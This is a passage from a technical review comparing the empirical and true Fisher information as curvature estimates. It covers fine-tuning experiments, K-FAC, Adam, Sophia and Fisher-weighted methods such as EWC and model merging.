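where $F$ is the true Fisher on the batch. For a small step, $\Delta^\top F \Delta$ is twice the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the update, summed over the batch. The denominator is the first-order change in the loss. A small $\gamma$ therefore means that the update lowers the loss a lot for a given change in the output distribution. Doubling $\Delta$ doubles both parts, so $\gamma$ depends only on the direction.

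The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the lowest possible value:

$$|\Delta^\top \nabla L| = |(F^{1/2}\Delta)^\top (F^{-1/2}\nabla L)| \le \sqrt{\Delta^\top F \Delta}\,\sqrt{\nabla L^\top F^{-1} \nabla L}$$

Hence $\gamma$ is at least $1/\sqrt{\nabla L^\top F^{-1}\nabla L}$, and when $F$ is invertible only multiples of the natural gradient $F^{-1}\nabla L$ reach this minimum. If $F$ is the curvature and the step has the best possible length, the loss falls by $1/(2\gamma^2)$, so doubling $\gamma$ cuts the achievable reduction to a quarter. For the two prompts, the values are:

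| Preconditioner | Step at probability 0.5 | Step at probability 0.99 | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain gradient) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.000 |
| True Fisher | 2 | 1.01 | 0.995 |
| Empirical Fisher | 2 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Corrected empirical Fisher | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.000 |

Even with the best step size, the empirical Fisher's direction achieves only about a twenty-fifth of the natural gradient's loss reduction.

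Computing $\gamma$ requires the product $F\Delta$, which takes two forward and two backward passes, without storing $F$. The minimum value of $\gamma$ is unknown for a large model, so we can use $\gamma$ to rank methods, but not to tell how far the best of them is from the natural gradient.

### Results on language and image tasks

Most experiments used T5-base, a language model with 223 million parameters, on seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence implies another. The model answers with a label word such as "yes" or "no", so the results provide little evidence about long responses, where many token scores add up.

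Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA and with prompt tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them, which gave 884,736 trainable parameters. Prompt tuning trains only a few vectors placed before the input, here 20 vectors with 15,360 parameters in total. A fifteenth experiment applied LoRA to ViT, an image classifier, on CIFAR100, a 100-class image dataset. They trained with batches of 32 and almost no damping, with $\lambda = 10^{-12}$ for prompt tuning and $10^{-7}$ for LoRA.

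The experiments measured $\gamma$ on 100 batches of 160 examples at each of several training checkpoints. The checkpoints came from runs with the standard optimisers AdamW or Adafactor, so every method started from the same parameters. At most checkpoints, the empirical Fisher gave a worse direction than the plain gradient. The corrected version did best for most of training, followed by the sampled Fisher and then the empirical Fisher. The other two beat the corrected version only at the start. The empirical and sampled Fisher did worse as the ratio between the largest and smallest gradients in a batch grew, as expected from the diagnosis.

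The test scores followed a similar pattern:

| Method | GLUE, prompt tuning | GLUE, LoRA | CIFAR100, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 48.1 | 63.1 | 31.0 |
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 67.4 | 77.3 | 91.3 |
| Sampled Fisher | 69.7 | 76.5 | 92.8 |
| Adafactor or AdamW | 77.1 | 80.1 | 93.9 |
| Corrected empirical Fisher | 79.3 | 79.3 | 94.3 |

The baseline was Adafactor for prompt tuning and AdamW for LoRA. The empirical Fisher failed badly, as the training losses show. On MNLI, prompt tuning ended with an average loss of 6.11, whereas assigning equal probability to the three possible answers would give 1.10, so the model had come to put high probability on wrong answers. This collapse is less visible in the test scores because they come from the point in training with the best validation accuracy.

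The severity of the failure varied by task. On SST-2, where the task is to classify sentences as positive or negative, the empirical Fisher scored 90.2 with prompt tuning and 92.1 with LoRA, while the corrected version scored 94.4 with both. On CoLA, the grammar task, the empirical Fisher scored −3.8 and 0.0, where zero means no correlation with the right answers.

The corrected version reached the lowest final training loss in 12 of the 15 experiments. It beat Adafactor on six of the seven prompt-tuning tasks and tied with AdamW on LoRA, where each did better on four of the eight tasks. It used neither momentum nor weight decay, which Wu and colleagues had not yet adapted to their method and which they think matter more for LoRA.

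Memory limits the exact method to small sets of trainable parameters, because it stores a separate gradient for every example in the batch. For 32 examples and the LoRA parameters above, these gradients take about 113 megabytes at four bytes per number. With the same batch size, full fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter model would take 512 gigabytes even at two bytes per number.

### Why the sampled Fisher also did poorly

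The sampled Fisher scored below plain gradient descent on GLUE with LoRA and only 2.3 points above it with prompt tuning. Bias from the training labels can't explain these results, because the sampled Fisher is an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher.

Part of the problem is that the inverse of an unbiased estimate is generally biased. For the prompt with probability 0.99, the true Fisher is 0.0099. A single draw from the model gives 0.0001 with probability 0.99 and 0.9801 with probability 0.01, which average to the true value. Dividing the gradient of 0.01 by these estimates gives a step of 100 or 0.01, so the average step is 99, while the true Fisher would give 1.01. Averaging many estimates before inverting would fix this, but these experiments used one draw per example and only the current batch. Wu and colleagues also point out that as the model learns, its sampled labels increasingly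 match the observed ones, so the sampled Fisher develops the same inverse scaling.

Low rank causes another problem. With 32 examples and one draw each, the sampled Fisher covers at most 32 directions. Unlike the empirical Fisher's directions, these generally miss part of the batch gradient. If $\hat A$ holds the sampled gradients as its rows, the update is

$$\Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\lambda}\left[I - \hat A^\top(\hat A \hat A^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat A\right]\nabla L$$

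As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the bracket removes every direction covered by the sampled gradients, and $1/\lambda$ multiplies the rest, by ten million when $\lambda = 10^{-7}$. The update can then lie almost entirely in directions for which the matrix has no curvature information. Drawing more labels would cover more directions, but each draw requires another backward pass, and a single draw already increased the running time by about 60 percent.

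The sampled Fisher also had less favourable settings. For GLUE, Wu and colleagues rescaled each empirical Fisher update to a set length that fell steadily to zero over training, and they searched for the best starting length. They used the same starting length for the sampled Fisher without a separate search. In a later experiment, they trained a ten-million-parameter image network from scratch and did run a separate search for the sampled Fisher. It reached 55.2 percent accuracy, slightly above plain gradient descent at 54.4, while the empirical Fisher reached 29.2 and the corrected version 58.6.

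Despite these problems, the sampled Fisher beat the empirical Fisher by 21.6 points with prompt tuning and 13.4 with LoRA, using the same damping and a schedule chosen for the empirical Fisher. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of the labels, but not the effect of a more accurate curvature estimate, because with almost no damping, changing the labels also changes which part of the gradient the matrix covers.

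### What damping changes

Practical optimisers rarely use so little damping. Wu and colleagues therefore measured $\gamma$ for a range of damping values on five tasks, at the beginning, middle and end of training. With well-chosen damping, the empirical Fisher could give a better direction than the plain gradient, and the sampled Fisher could match the corrected version. The best damping value varied greatly between tasks and stages of training, whereas the corrected version worked well with any value near zero.

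The two prompts show why the best damping changes during training. With damping, the empirical Fisher update moves each logit in proportion to $g/(g^2 + \lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.0102$ the two steps are 1.92 and 0.97, in the same proportion as the natural gradient's 2 and 1.01. If training then raises the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.999, matching the natural gradient's direction requires $\lambda = 0.00011$, about 90 times smaller. If the damping stays at its old value, the first step is 50 times the second, when it should be only 1.11 times as large. With more than two examples, usually no single value of $\lambda$ gives all the steps the right proportions.

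Heavy damping makes the preconditioned update point in essentially the same direction as the plain gradient. A search over a wide enough range of damping values can therefore always find a direction about as good as the plain gradient, whatever the empirical Fisher contains. Improving on the plain gradient is more informative because it means the empirical Fisher retained some usable information about curvature.

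The training runs support the claim that the empirical Fisher fails as a preconditioner when an optimiser inverts it from a single small batch with almost no damping, but the measurements above undermine the broader claim that it fails outright. Wu and colleagues did not train a model with well-damped empirical Fisher updates, so it is still unknown how such an optimiser would compare with AdamW. Kunstner and colleagues did tune the damping in their regression tests and still found poor updates on several datasets, but they kept the damping fixed during each run.

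### Kronecker-factored and other recent methods

The full matrix is too large for most fine-tuning, so practical methods approximate it layer by layer. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces a layer's Fisher block with the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. One is computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs, and only the second depends on the labels. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ to 34 million.

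The original K-FAC samples those labels from the model. Dangel and colleagues call the resulting gradients "would-be gradients", since they are the gradients the model would have if the sampled labels were correct. Many implementations use the observed labels instead. In a preliminary test on three LoRA tasks with almost no damping, Wu and colleagues divided each example's contribution to the output-gradient factor by $s_n$. At most stages, this gave a lower $\gamma$ than K-FAC with either sampled labels or observed labels without the division. They also mention proposals to use infinitely large damping on that factor, which would leave only the input factor and remove the labels' influence on the preconditioner.

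Yudin, Grishina and colleagues (2025), in *DyKAF*, approximate an empirical Fisher built from the batch gradients of successive training steps, so the labels are observed. Their optimiser is a modification of SOAP, which also uses observed labels and divides by a square root of squared gradients. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on GLUE and Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on five other benchmarks:

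| Optimiser | RoBERTa-Large, average score | Qwen3-8B with LoRA, average score |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 87.7 | 60.0 |
| Muon | 87.1 | 60.6 |
| SOAP | 86.8 | 60.6 |
| DyKAF | 88.0 | 61.8 |

DyKAF's gains were uneven. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 47 on MathQA, four points above the next best, but 39 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where SOAP and Muon scored 42. None of the optimisers used sampled labels, so the comparison tests a more accurate way to compress the empirical Fisher and does not compare it with the true Fisher. The results suggest that a matrix built from observed labels can be useful in fine-tuning when combined with a square root and averaging over steps.

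*FILO* (2026) also builds a preconditioner for LoRA from training gradients, and therefore from observed labels. It keeps only diagonal Kronecker factors and takes their square root. The paper says it chose this form over Shampoo, SOAP and K-FAC to save memory. For an $m \times n$ weight matrix, its preconditioner needs memory proportional to $m+n$, while those methods need memory proportional to $m^2+n^2$.

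*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) uses curvature only to choose the starting values of the LoRA matrices, then trains them with an ordinary optimiser. It computes a Kronecker-factored Gauss–Newton matrix from derivatives of the model's outputs. This needs neither observed nor sampled labels, although the gradient being preconditioned still comes from the training answers. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B reached 56.1 percent accuracy on GSM8K with this method and 52.2 percent with LoRA-One, which chooses its starting values from the raw gradient.

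That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because LoRA-One also shifts the model's initial weights. With the same kind of shift, the curvature-guided method reached 53.4 percent, 1.3 points above LoRA-One. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the shifted version scored 43.7, below LoRA-One's 45.2. These results are evidence about whether curvature helps to choose a starting point, but not about whether observed labels would have worked as well.

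*Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) uses observed labels to compute K-FAC factors from the loss gradients of a small batch, then initialises LoRA in the directions with the least Fisher energy. The empirical Fisher understates curvature on answers the model has already learned, so some of those directions may matter for existing knowledge. *Between Gradient and Natural Gradient* (2026) treats such initialisations as points on a continuum between the gradient and the natural gradient.

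K-FAC can be computed with or without observed labels, so a K-FAC result counts as evidence for the empirical Fisher only if the implementation used observed labels. Saha, Rajbangshi and colleagues, in *GRIT*, precondition LoRA updates with K-FAC. Zheng and Proutiere note that GRIT's factors describe only the small space in which LoRA already operates. *Beyond SGD, Without SVD* (2026) applies both K-FAC and Shampoo to LoRA and reports results that match or improve on LoRA baselines on GLUE and two other text datasets. Shampoo uses the training gradients, and therefore observed labels.

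## Adam and other optimisers that use squared gradients

Most people train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than by inverting a full empirical Fisher matrix. Both optimisers keep a running average of squared gradients for each parameter and divide the update by the square root of that average. If this average approximated the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, Adam's success would suggest that observed labels are good enough for estimating curvature.

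### The claim in the Adam paper

Given the batch gradient $\bar g_t$ at step $t$, Adam computes for each parameter

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,\bar g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g_t^2, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, call $\hat v_t$ "an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix". They add that the square root makes Adam more conservative than the natural gradient. They neither derive the approximation nor measure its accuracy. In this passage they cite work by Pascanu and Bengio, which Kunstner and colleagues credit with an early warning about the difference between the empirical and true Fisher.

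Adam's running average of squared gradients differs from the diagonal of the true Fisher partly because Adam uses gradients of the training loss, which are computed with observed labels rather than labels sampled from the model. The average therefore has the errors of the empirical Fisher, as well as others of its own.

Adam also squares the gradient after averaging it over the batch. As shown earlier, the result mixes the variance $\sigma^2$ of a parameter's individual gradients with their squared mean $g^2$. For a batch of $B$ independent predictions, it averages $\sigma^2/B + g^2$ before any rescaling. The table uses $g = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, and its last column compares this parameter with another that has the same mean gradient but a variance of 100.

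| Batch size | Average accumulator | Share from the squared mean | Mean gradient divided by root of accumulator | Accumulator of the noisier parameter, relative to this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1% | 0.10 | 99 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.71 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 99% | 0.995 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010001 | 99.99% | 1.00 | 1.01 |

As the batch size $B$ grows, the squared mean gradient $g^2$ makes up more of the accumulator and the variance term $\sigma^2/B$ makes up less. The two terms are equal at $B = \sigma^2/g^2$, which is 100 in this example but a million for a parameter whose mean gradient is a thousandth of its standard deviation. Near the minimum of a well-specified model, the variance $\sigma^2$ roughly matches the curvature. In this example, a hundredfold difference in curvature would then appear almost fully in the accumulator at batch size 1 and barely at all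 at a million.

The accumulator also averages over gradients computed at earlier parameter values. At the default $\beta_2 = 0.999$, it covers roughly the last 1,000 steps (Li and colleagues give 10,000, which does not follow from the formula). If a parameter's gradient suddenly shrinks tenfold, its square shrinks a hundredfold, and the accumulator takes about 4,600 steps to get within a factor of two of the new value, which is longer than many fine-tuning runs. Liu and colleagues found that $\beta_2 = 0.95$ worked better for pre-training language models, and this value shortens the delay to about 90 steps.

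Adam divides each gradient by the square root of its accumulator, so it would only partly correct for differences in curvature even if the accumulator held the exact curvatures. For two parameters with curvatures of 100 and 1, Adam would divide the gradients by 10 and 1. The natural gradient would divide them by 100 and 1, which would correct for the difference completely.

Adam's square root can partly offset an error of the empirical Fisher. For a single answer to which the model gives probability $p$, the empirical Fisher of the logit is $(1-p)^2$. Its root is $1-p$, which is close to the true value $p(1-p)$ once the model has memorised the answer and $p$ is near 1. The correction does not extend to the rest of the network, because the true Fisher for a parameter contains $J^2$, where $J$ is the logit's derivative with respect to that parameter, while the root contains only $|J|$. Taking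 the root would also halve the exponents of the power laws that Zhang and colleagues measured near minima, from 1.08–1.51 to 0.54–0.76. A 10,000-fold difference in curvature would then appear in Adam's denominator as a 140- to 1,000-fold difference.

### Adapting to noise

The empirical Fisher also has a meaning that involves no model distribution. It is the second moment of the gradient from one randomly chosen example, so it splits into the noise covariance $\Sigma$ and the squared mean:

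$$\tilde F = \Sigma + \nabla L\,\nabla L^\top$$

Kunstner and colleagues suggest that methods based on the empirical Fisher may work because they take shorter steps where the gradient is noisy. This can be sensible even when the matrix is a very poor estimate of curvature. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the data had variances of 100 and 0.01 in two coordinates, while the loss had curvature 1 in both. A single example gives a much less reliable gradient for the first coordinate, which is a good reason to move less along it.

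The best amount of shrinkage follows from a short calculation. Let $\hat g$ be a noisy gradient with mean $g$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and choose the factor $d$ that brings $d\hat g$ closest to $g$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(d\hat g - g)^2\right] = d^2(g^2+\sigma^2) - 2dg^2 + g^2, \qquad d = \frac{g^2}{g^2+\sigma^2}$$

The denominator of the factor $g^2/(g^2 + \sigma^2)$ is the diagonal entry of the empirical Fisher. With $g = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the factor is about 0.01. Without noise, it is 1. The $g^2$ in the numerator therefore prevents the steps from growing as the gradient shrinks, which was the problem in Martens's one-parameter example. Kunstner and colleagues attribute the factor to Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2013) and the proof of its optimality to Balles and Hennig (2018).

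The idea of adapting to noise is older than Adam. Kunstner and colleagues describe a 2007 result by Le Roux, Manzagol and Bengio, who showed that the update $\Sigma^{-1}\hat g$ maximises the probability of lowering the loss. Le Roux and his co-authors called their method an online natural gradient, but their explicit aim was to adapt to gradient noise. For the mean gradient, $\Sigma$ and $\tilde F$ give the same direction. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a rule for inverting a matrix plus an outer product, yields

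$$\tilde F^{-1}\nabla L = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\nabla L}{1+\nabla L^\top \Sigma^{-1}\nabla L}$$

Preconditioning the mean gradient with the full empirical Fisher therefore always adapts its direction to noise, whatever the purpose.

Kunstner and colleagues present noise adaptation only as a possible explanation. The ideal factor requires the mean gradient, which would take a pass over the whole dataset to compute, and it is unclear how to estimate the factor reliably from a batch. The factor also contains no square root. *Escaping Saddle Points with Adaptive Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a different noise-based argument that includes the square root. Where the mean gradient is zero, dividing by the root of the second moment makes the noise equally strong in all directions, because $\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2} = I$. This helps the optimiser leave saddle points, where the gradient is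 zero but the loss can still fall.

Recent papers still disagree about how to describe Adam's learning rates. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) says they can be seen as approximating the curvature adjustments of second-order methods, while *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026) says they adapt to the geometry of the noise.

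Kunstner and colleagues (2023) found that Adam's advantage over plain SGD is much more visible with large batches, a result cited in *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). If noise adaptation were the main reason for the advantage, the advantage should instead shrink with larger batches, which are less noisy.

### Adam as sign descent

Without its moving averages, Adam divides each gradient by its own absolute value, which leaves only the sign, so every parameter moves by $\alpha$. Adam's first step does this, apart from $\epsilon$, because the correction for starting the averages at zero makes $\hat m_1 = \bar g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = \bar g_1^2$.

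At later steps the ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is usually between −1 and 1. Kingma and Ba call it a signal-to-noise ratio and consider it desirable that Adam takes smaller steps when the gradient is uncertain. In the table above, the corresponding ratio rises from 0.10 at batch size 1 to almost 1 at batch size 10,000. Adam therefore comes closer to sign descent as batches grow, and its lead over SGD is also clearest with large batches.

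Sign descent can be justified without curvature. Suppose no parameter may change by more than $\eta$. To first order, the loss falls most if every parameter changes by the full $\eta$, against the sign of its slope. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, conclude that Adam without moving averages is a "squarely first-order" method, steepest descent under a particular norm. Nagwekar (2025), in *Towards Guided Descent*, lists the lack of a theory for the moving averages among the limitations of this framework.

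### Removing the square root

If sign descent explains the advantage of Adam-like methods, removing the square root should eliminate that advantage, because the update no longer cancels the gradient's magnitude. Lin and colleagues removed the root from RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum. The change did not hurt performance on transformers, and it closed the gap with SGD on convolutional networks, where RMSProp generalises worse. They conclude that adaptivity, as well as sign descent, may explain why these methods beat SGD on transformers.

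Lin and colleagues also looked at why the square root became standard. Early work on RMSProp tuned a single learning rate and kept it fixed during training. When they reproduced that scheme, the root helped. A fixed learning rate can make a root-free method oscillate near a minimum, so current schedules, which lower the learning rate over time, may make the root unnecessary.

Lin and colleagues base their case for a second-order interpretation partly on how the update responds to a change of units. Suppose we replace a parameter $\theta$ by $u$, with $\theta = au$ and $a > 0$. The gradient with respect to $u$ is $a$ times as large, and its square is $a^2$ times as large. Without the square root, $u$ moves by $ag/(a^2 s)$, where $g$ is the gradient and $s$ the accumulator for $\theta$, so $\theta$ moves by $g/s$ whatever the value of $a$. With the square root, $\theta$ moves by $ag/\sqrt{s}$,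 which depends on the units. Newton's method and the natural gradient have the same invariance as the update without the square root, and Lin and colleagues call the root a fundamental difference between adaptive and second-order methods.

However, any accumulator of squared gradients has this invariance once the root is removed, including one built from observed labels. Removing the root gives the method the form of a second-order update but doesn't correct its curvature estimate. It does help methods that use full matrices in practice, because matrix roots require high numerical precision. Lin and colleagues' root-free version of Shampoo runs in 16-bit arithmetic and trains about twice as fast as the original.

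Other work interprets the square root differently. *Second-order Information in First-order Optimization Methods* (2019) treats Adam and its forerunner AdaGrad as relaxations of the natural gradient. In *Remove that Square Root*, Choudhury, Tupitsa and colleagues (2024) designed a root-free version of AdaGrad and proved that it converges at a rate matching the best known for AdaGrad and Adam. Their proof does not require the accumulator to approximate curvature.

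### Sophia: an optimiser with sampled labels

Sophia-G replaces Adam's accumulator with an estimate based on labels drawn from the model, the Gauss–Newton–Bartlett estimate described earlier. Liu and colleagues compute it every ten steps and average it over time to get $h_t$. The update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m_t}{\max(\gamma h_t,\,\epsilon)},\,1\right)$$

where the clip function limits each entry to the range from −1 to 1. There is no square root. The constant $\gamma$ determines how many entries reach the limit, and Liu and colleagues recommend a value that leaves 10 to 50 percent of them unclipped. The other 50 to 90 percent move by exactly $\eta$, as in sign descent. The curvature estimate therefore sets the exact step size for only a minority of parameters at any one time.

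Liu and colleagues report that Sophia reaches the same validation loss as AdamW in half the steps, with about half the compute and time. They compared a complete Sophia run with a complete AdamW run of twice the length. This is fairer than reading AdamW's loss halfway through a long run, when its learning rate is still high. With equal numbers of steps, the validation losses were:

| Model size | AdamW | Sophia-G | Difference |
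|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.921 | 2.875 | 0.046 |
| 355 million | 2.691 | 2.627 | 0.064 |
| 770 million | 2.613 | 2.524 | 0.089 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.250 | 2.218 | 0.032 |
| 6.6 billion | 1.992 | 1.969 | 0.023 |

The gap grows with size among the first three models. The last two used a different architecture and dataset, so their smaller gaps do not show that the trend reverses.

The most relevant ablation replaced the sampled-label estimate with an average of squared training gradients, keeping the clipping and the ten-step interval. Sampled labels gave better results. This favours the true Fisher over the empirical one in a language-model optimiser, but the labels were not the only difference. With observed labels, the squared batch gradient also contains the square of the mean gradient, and an empirical Fisher that squared each prediction's gradient separately might have done better.

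Other ablations show that Sophia depends on clipping. Clipping alone, with no preconditioner, beat AdamW, and adding the curvature estimate improved the result further. Training without clipping diverged when the estimate was refreshed only every five steps, but with clipping Sophia beat AdamW even when the estimate was refreshed every hundred steps.

A later outside study produced very different results. Nayak, White and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Stochastic Update Bias in Preconditioned Language Model Optimizers*, trained a model with the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 architecture from scratch. With the same batch size and learning rate, Sophia-G reached a higher held-out loss than AdamW (6.665 against 4.836). However, Nayak and colleagues designed these runs to compare each optimiser with a corrected version of itself, not with the other optimiser. One pass over their training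 set takes 500 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues used 2,000 steps just to raise the learning rate and trained for at least 100,000. The result is a reason not to expect a twofold speed-up in every setting, but it does not test the original claim under comparable conditions.

### Bias from noisy preconditioners

Nayak and colleagues studied two errors that arise even when the gradient and preconditioner estimates are both unbiased. The first is the inversion bias that also affected the sampled Fisher in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Adam divides by the square root of its estimate, which produces less of this bias than dividing by the estimate itself. For example, if the true value is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the inverse averages 4/3 and the inverse square root averages about 1.12, when both should be 1.

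The other error arises because the same batch is used to compute both the gradient and the preconditioner. An unusually large gradient therefore makes the denominator unusually large too, so the average update differs from the update that the average gradient and preconditioner would give. Nayak and colleagues remove this dependence by using different parts of the batch for the two estimates. To correct the inversion error, they estimate it from how much the preconditioner varies across small groups of examples and subtract that estimate.

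| Optimiser | Pre-training loss, standard | Pre-training loss, corrected | Change in instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4.836 | 4.687 | −0.001 |
| Sophia-G | 6.665 | 6.595 | 0.000 |
| Shampoo | 5.792 | 5.681 | 0.000 |

The pre-training gains may not come entirely from removing bias. The corrected AdamW run used a higher learning rate for most layers, and the corrected Shampoo run used a higher one overall. The corrected Sophia-G and Shampoo runs used 512 examples for the gradient and another 512 for the preconditioner, while the standard runs used 512 in total. In instruction tuning, the setting closest to ordinary fine-tuning, the correction made almost no difference.

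Splitting the batch also made AdamW's steps too small, because computing the denominator from only half the batch doubled the variance term in $\sigma^2/B + g^2$. Nayak and colleagues solved this by dividing the batch into 64 groups and pairing each group's gradient with a denominator computed from the other 63. All these corrections aim to average more accurately whatever the optimiser already squares, which for AdamW is still a gradient computed with observed labels.

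### When plain gradient descent does as well

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether language models need Adam in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers. They trained three models with four optimisers. RMSProp keeps Adam's squared-gradient accumulator but not its momentum, SGD with momentum does the reverse, and plain SGD has neither. The scores are averages over six mathematics and science benchmarks:

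| Model and maximum response length | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD with momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 3,000 tokens | 55.6 | 57.5 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, 8,000 tokens | 69.5 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 3,000 tokens | 46.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8,000 tokens | 58.2 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3,000 tokens | 29.2 | 29.5 | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 27.6 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 29.6 |

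SGD roughly matched AdamW, although it needed a much larger learning rate. RMSProp beat SGD in four of the six comparisons, but its average lead across all six was only 0.35 points. Two of the benchmarks have 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either raises the score by 3.3 points. In a separate test on code generation, SGD beat AdamW by about eight points when the model had one attempt per problem.

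Mukherjee and colleagues had predicted this result partly from the accumulator $v$. The standard deviation of $\sqrt{v}$ across parameters was about 22 times larger in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning, and they reasoned that similar values across parameters would make individual learning rates unnecessary. But the standard deviation also depends on the overall size of the gradients. Making every gradient 22 times smaller would reduce it by the same factor without changing the ratios between parameters, and Adam's relative step sizes depend on those ratios. The training runs are therefore better evidence than this measurement.

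SGD and AdamW reached similar scores, but in Qwen3 8B, AdamW noticeably changed about 10 percent of the parameters and SGD about 0.01 percent.

### What training speed can establish about curvature

The main explanations for Adam's advantage make different predictions, and each one faces a result that it does not explain by itself:

| Proposed source of the advantage | Prediction | Complicating result |
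|---|---|---|
| Curvature | A better curvature estimate should train faster | Sampled labels beat observed ones in Sophia, but clipping with no curvature estimate already beat AdamW |
| Gradient noise | The advantage should shrink with large batches | The gap to SGD is more visible with large batches |
| Sign descent | Removing the square root should remove the advantage | Root-free RMSProp did as well on transformers |

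These explanations can all be partly right, because training speed depends on the combined effect of an optimiser's many components. Adam's success shows that its steps are useful with the usual batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. It does not show that the accumulator approximates the Fisher, because Adam could also succeed mainly by acting like sign descent. Similarly, SGD's success in reinforcement learning does not show that all parameters have similar curvature there. The curvature may vary in ways that the accumulator misses, or that matter little for the small changes such training makes.

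A cleaner experiment would change only the labels, keeping the clipping, averaging and schedule fixed and tuning both versions equally. It would also square each prediction's gradient separately, so that squaring the batch mean does not interfere. If sampled labels consistently performed better, that would be good evidence that they produce a better preconditioner. But a better preconditioner need not be a more accurate curvature matrix. In some of Thomas and colleagues' simulations, the exact Hessian performed worse than plain SGD. Testing the accumulator's accuracy as a curvature estimate requires comparing it directly with the exact curvature, or with a well-averaged sampled Fisher, at the same parameters.

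## Tests in parameter importance, forgetting, merging and data attribution

Outside optimisation, many methods use the diagonal of a Fisher matrix to measure how much each parameter matters to a task, and so decide which parameters to protect or delete, or how to combine several models. Most of these methods need only a ranking or relative weights and never multiply a gradient by the inverse of the matrix. The empirical Fisher's unstable overall scale, a serious problem in optimisation, therefore often has no effect. Influence functions, which trace a model's outputs back to its training examples, are the main exception because they need the inverse.

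### What each method takes from the diagonal

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant to stop a network from losing old abilities when it learns a new task. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{EWC}}(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{\mathrm{old}})^2$$

Here $\theta^{\mathrm{old}}$ holds the parameters after the old task, $F_j$ is the diagonal Fisher entry of parameter $j$ on the old data, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. At a minimum of the old loss the gradient is zero, so a small change $\delta$ raises that loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. EWC replaces $H$ with the diagonal Fisher. If every $F_j$ is $c$ times too large, dividing $\lambda$ by $c$ gives the same penalty, so tuning $\lambda$ implicitly corrects the overall scale.

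Fisher-weighted merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one model. Each version $m$ contributes a penalty $\tfrac12 F_{m,j}(\theta_j - \theta_{m,j})^2$ for moving away from its own parameters, and the sum of these penalties is lowest at

$$\theta_j = \frac{\sum_m F_{m,j}\,\theta_{m,j}}{\sum_m F_{m,j}}$$

A factor common to all the Fisher values cancels in the merging formula. The formula divides by Fisher values, but a tiny Fisher entry cannot cause a huge step because the result is a weighted average, which always lies between the values in the individual models.

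But the factor must be the same for every model. Suppose two models share one logit, and the first gives its training answers a probability of 0.99 while the second gives them 0.9. Their true Fisher values are 0.0099 and 0.09, so the first model gets about 10 percent of the weight. Their empirical values are 0.0001 and 0.01, which reduces the first model's share to 1 percent. The empirical Fisher gives a model less weight the better it has memorised its training set. EWC has the same problem if one $\lambda$ multiplies the Fisher values of several old tasks.

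Fisher pruning removes the parameters with the lowest values of $\theta_j^2F_j$, because setting parameter $j$ to zero at a minimum of the loss raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\theta_j^2F_j$. FISH Mask, which changes only a small part of a model, selects the parameters with the largest $F_j$.

| Method | What it uses | Same wrong factor on every entry | Entries raised to a power above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
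| FISH Mask | Order of $F_j$ | No effect | No effect |
| Fisher pruning | Order of $\theta_j^2F_j$ | No effect | Can change which parameters it removes |
| Fisher-weighted merging | Ratios of $F_j$ between models | No effect | Changes the weights |
| EWC | Values of $\lambda F_j$ | A new $\lambda$ corrects it | Changes the relative penalties |

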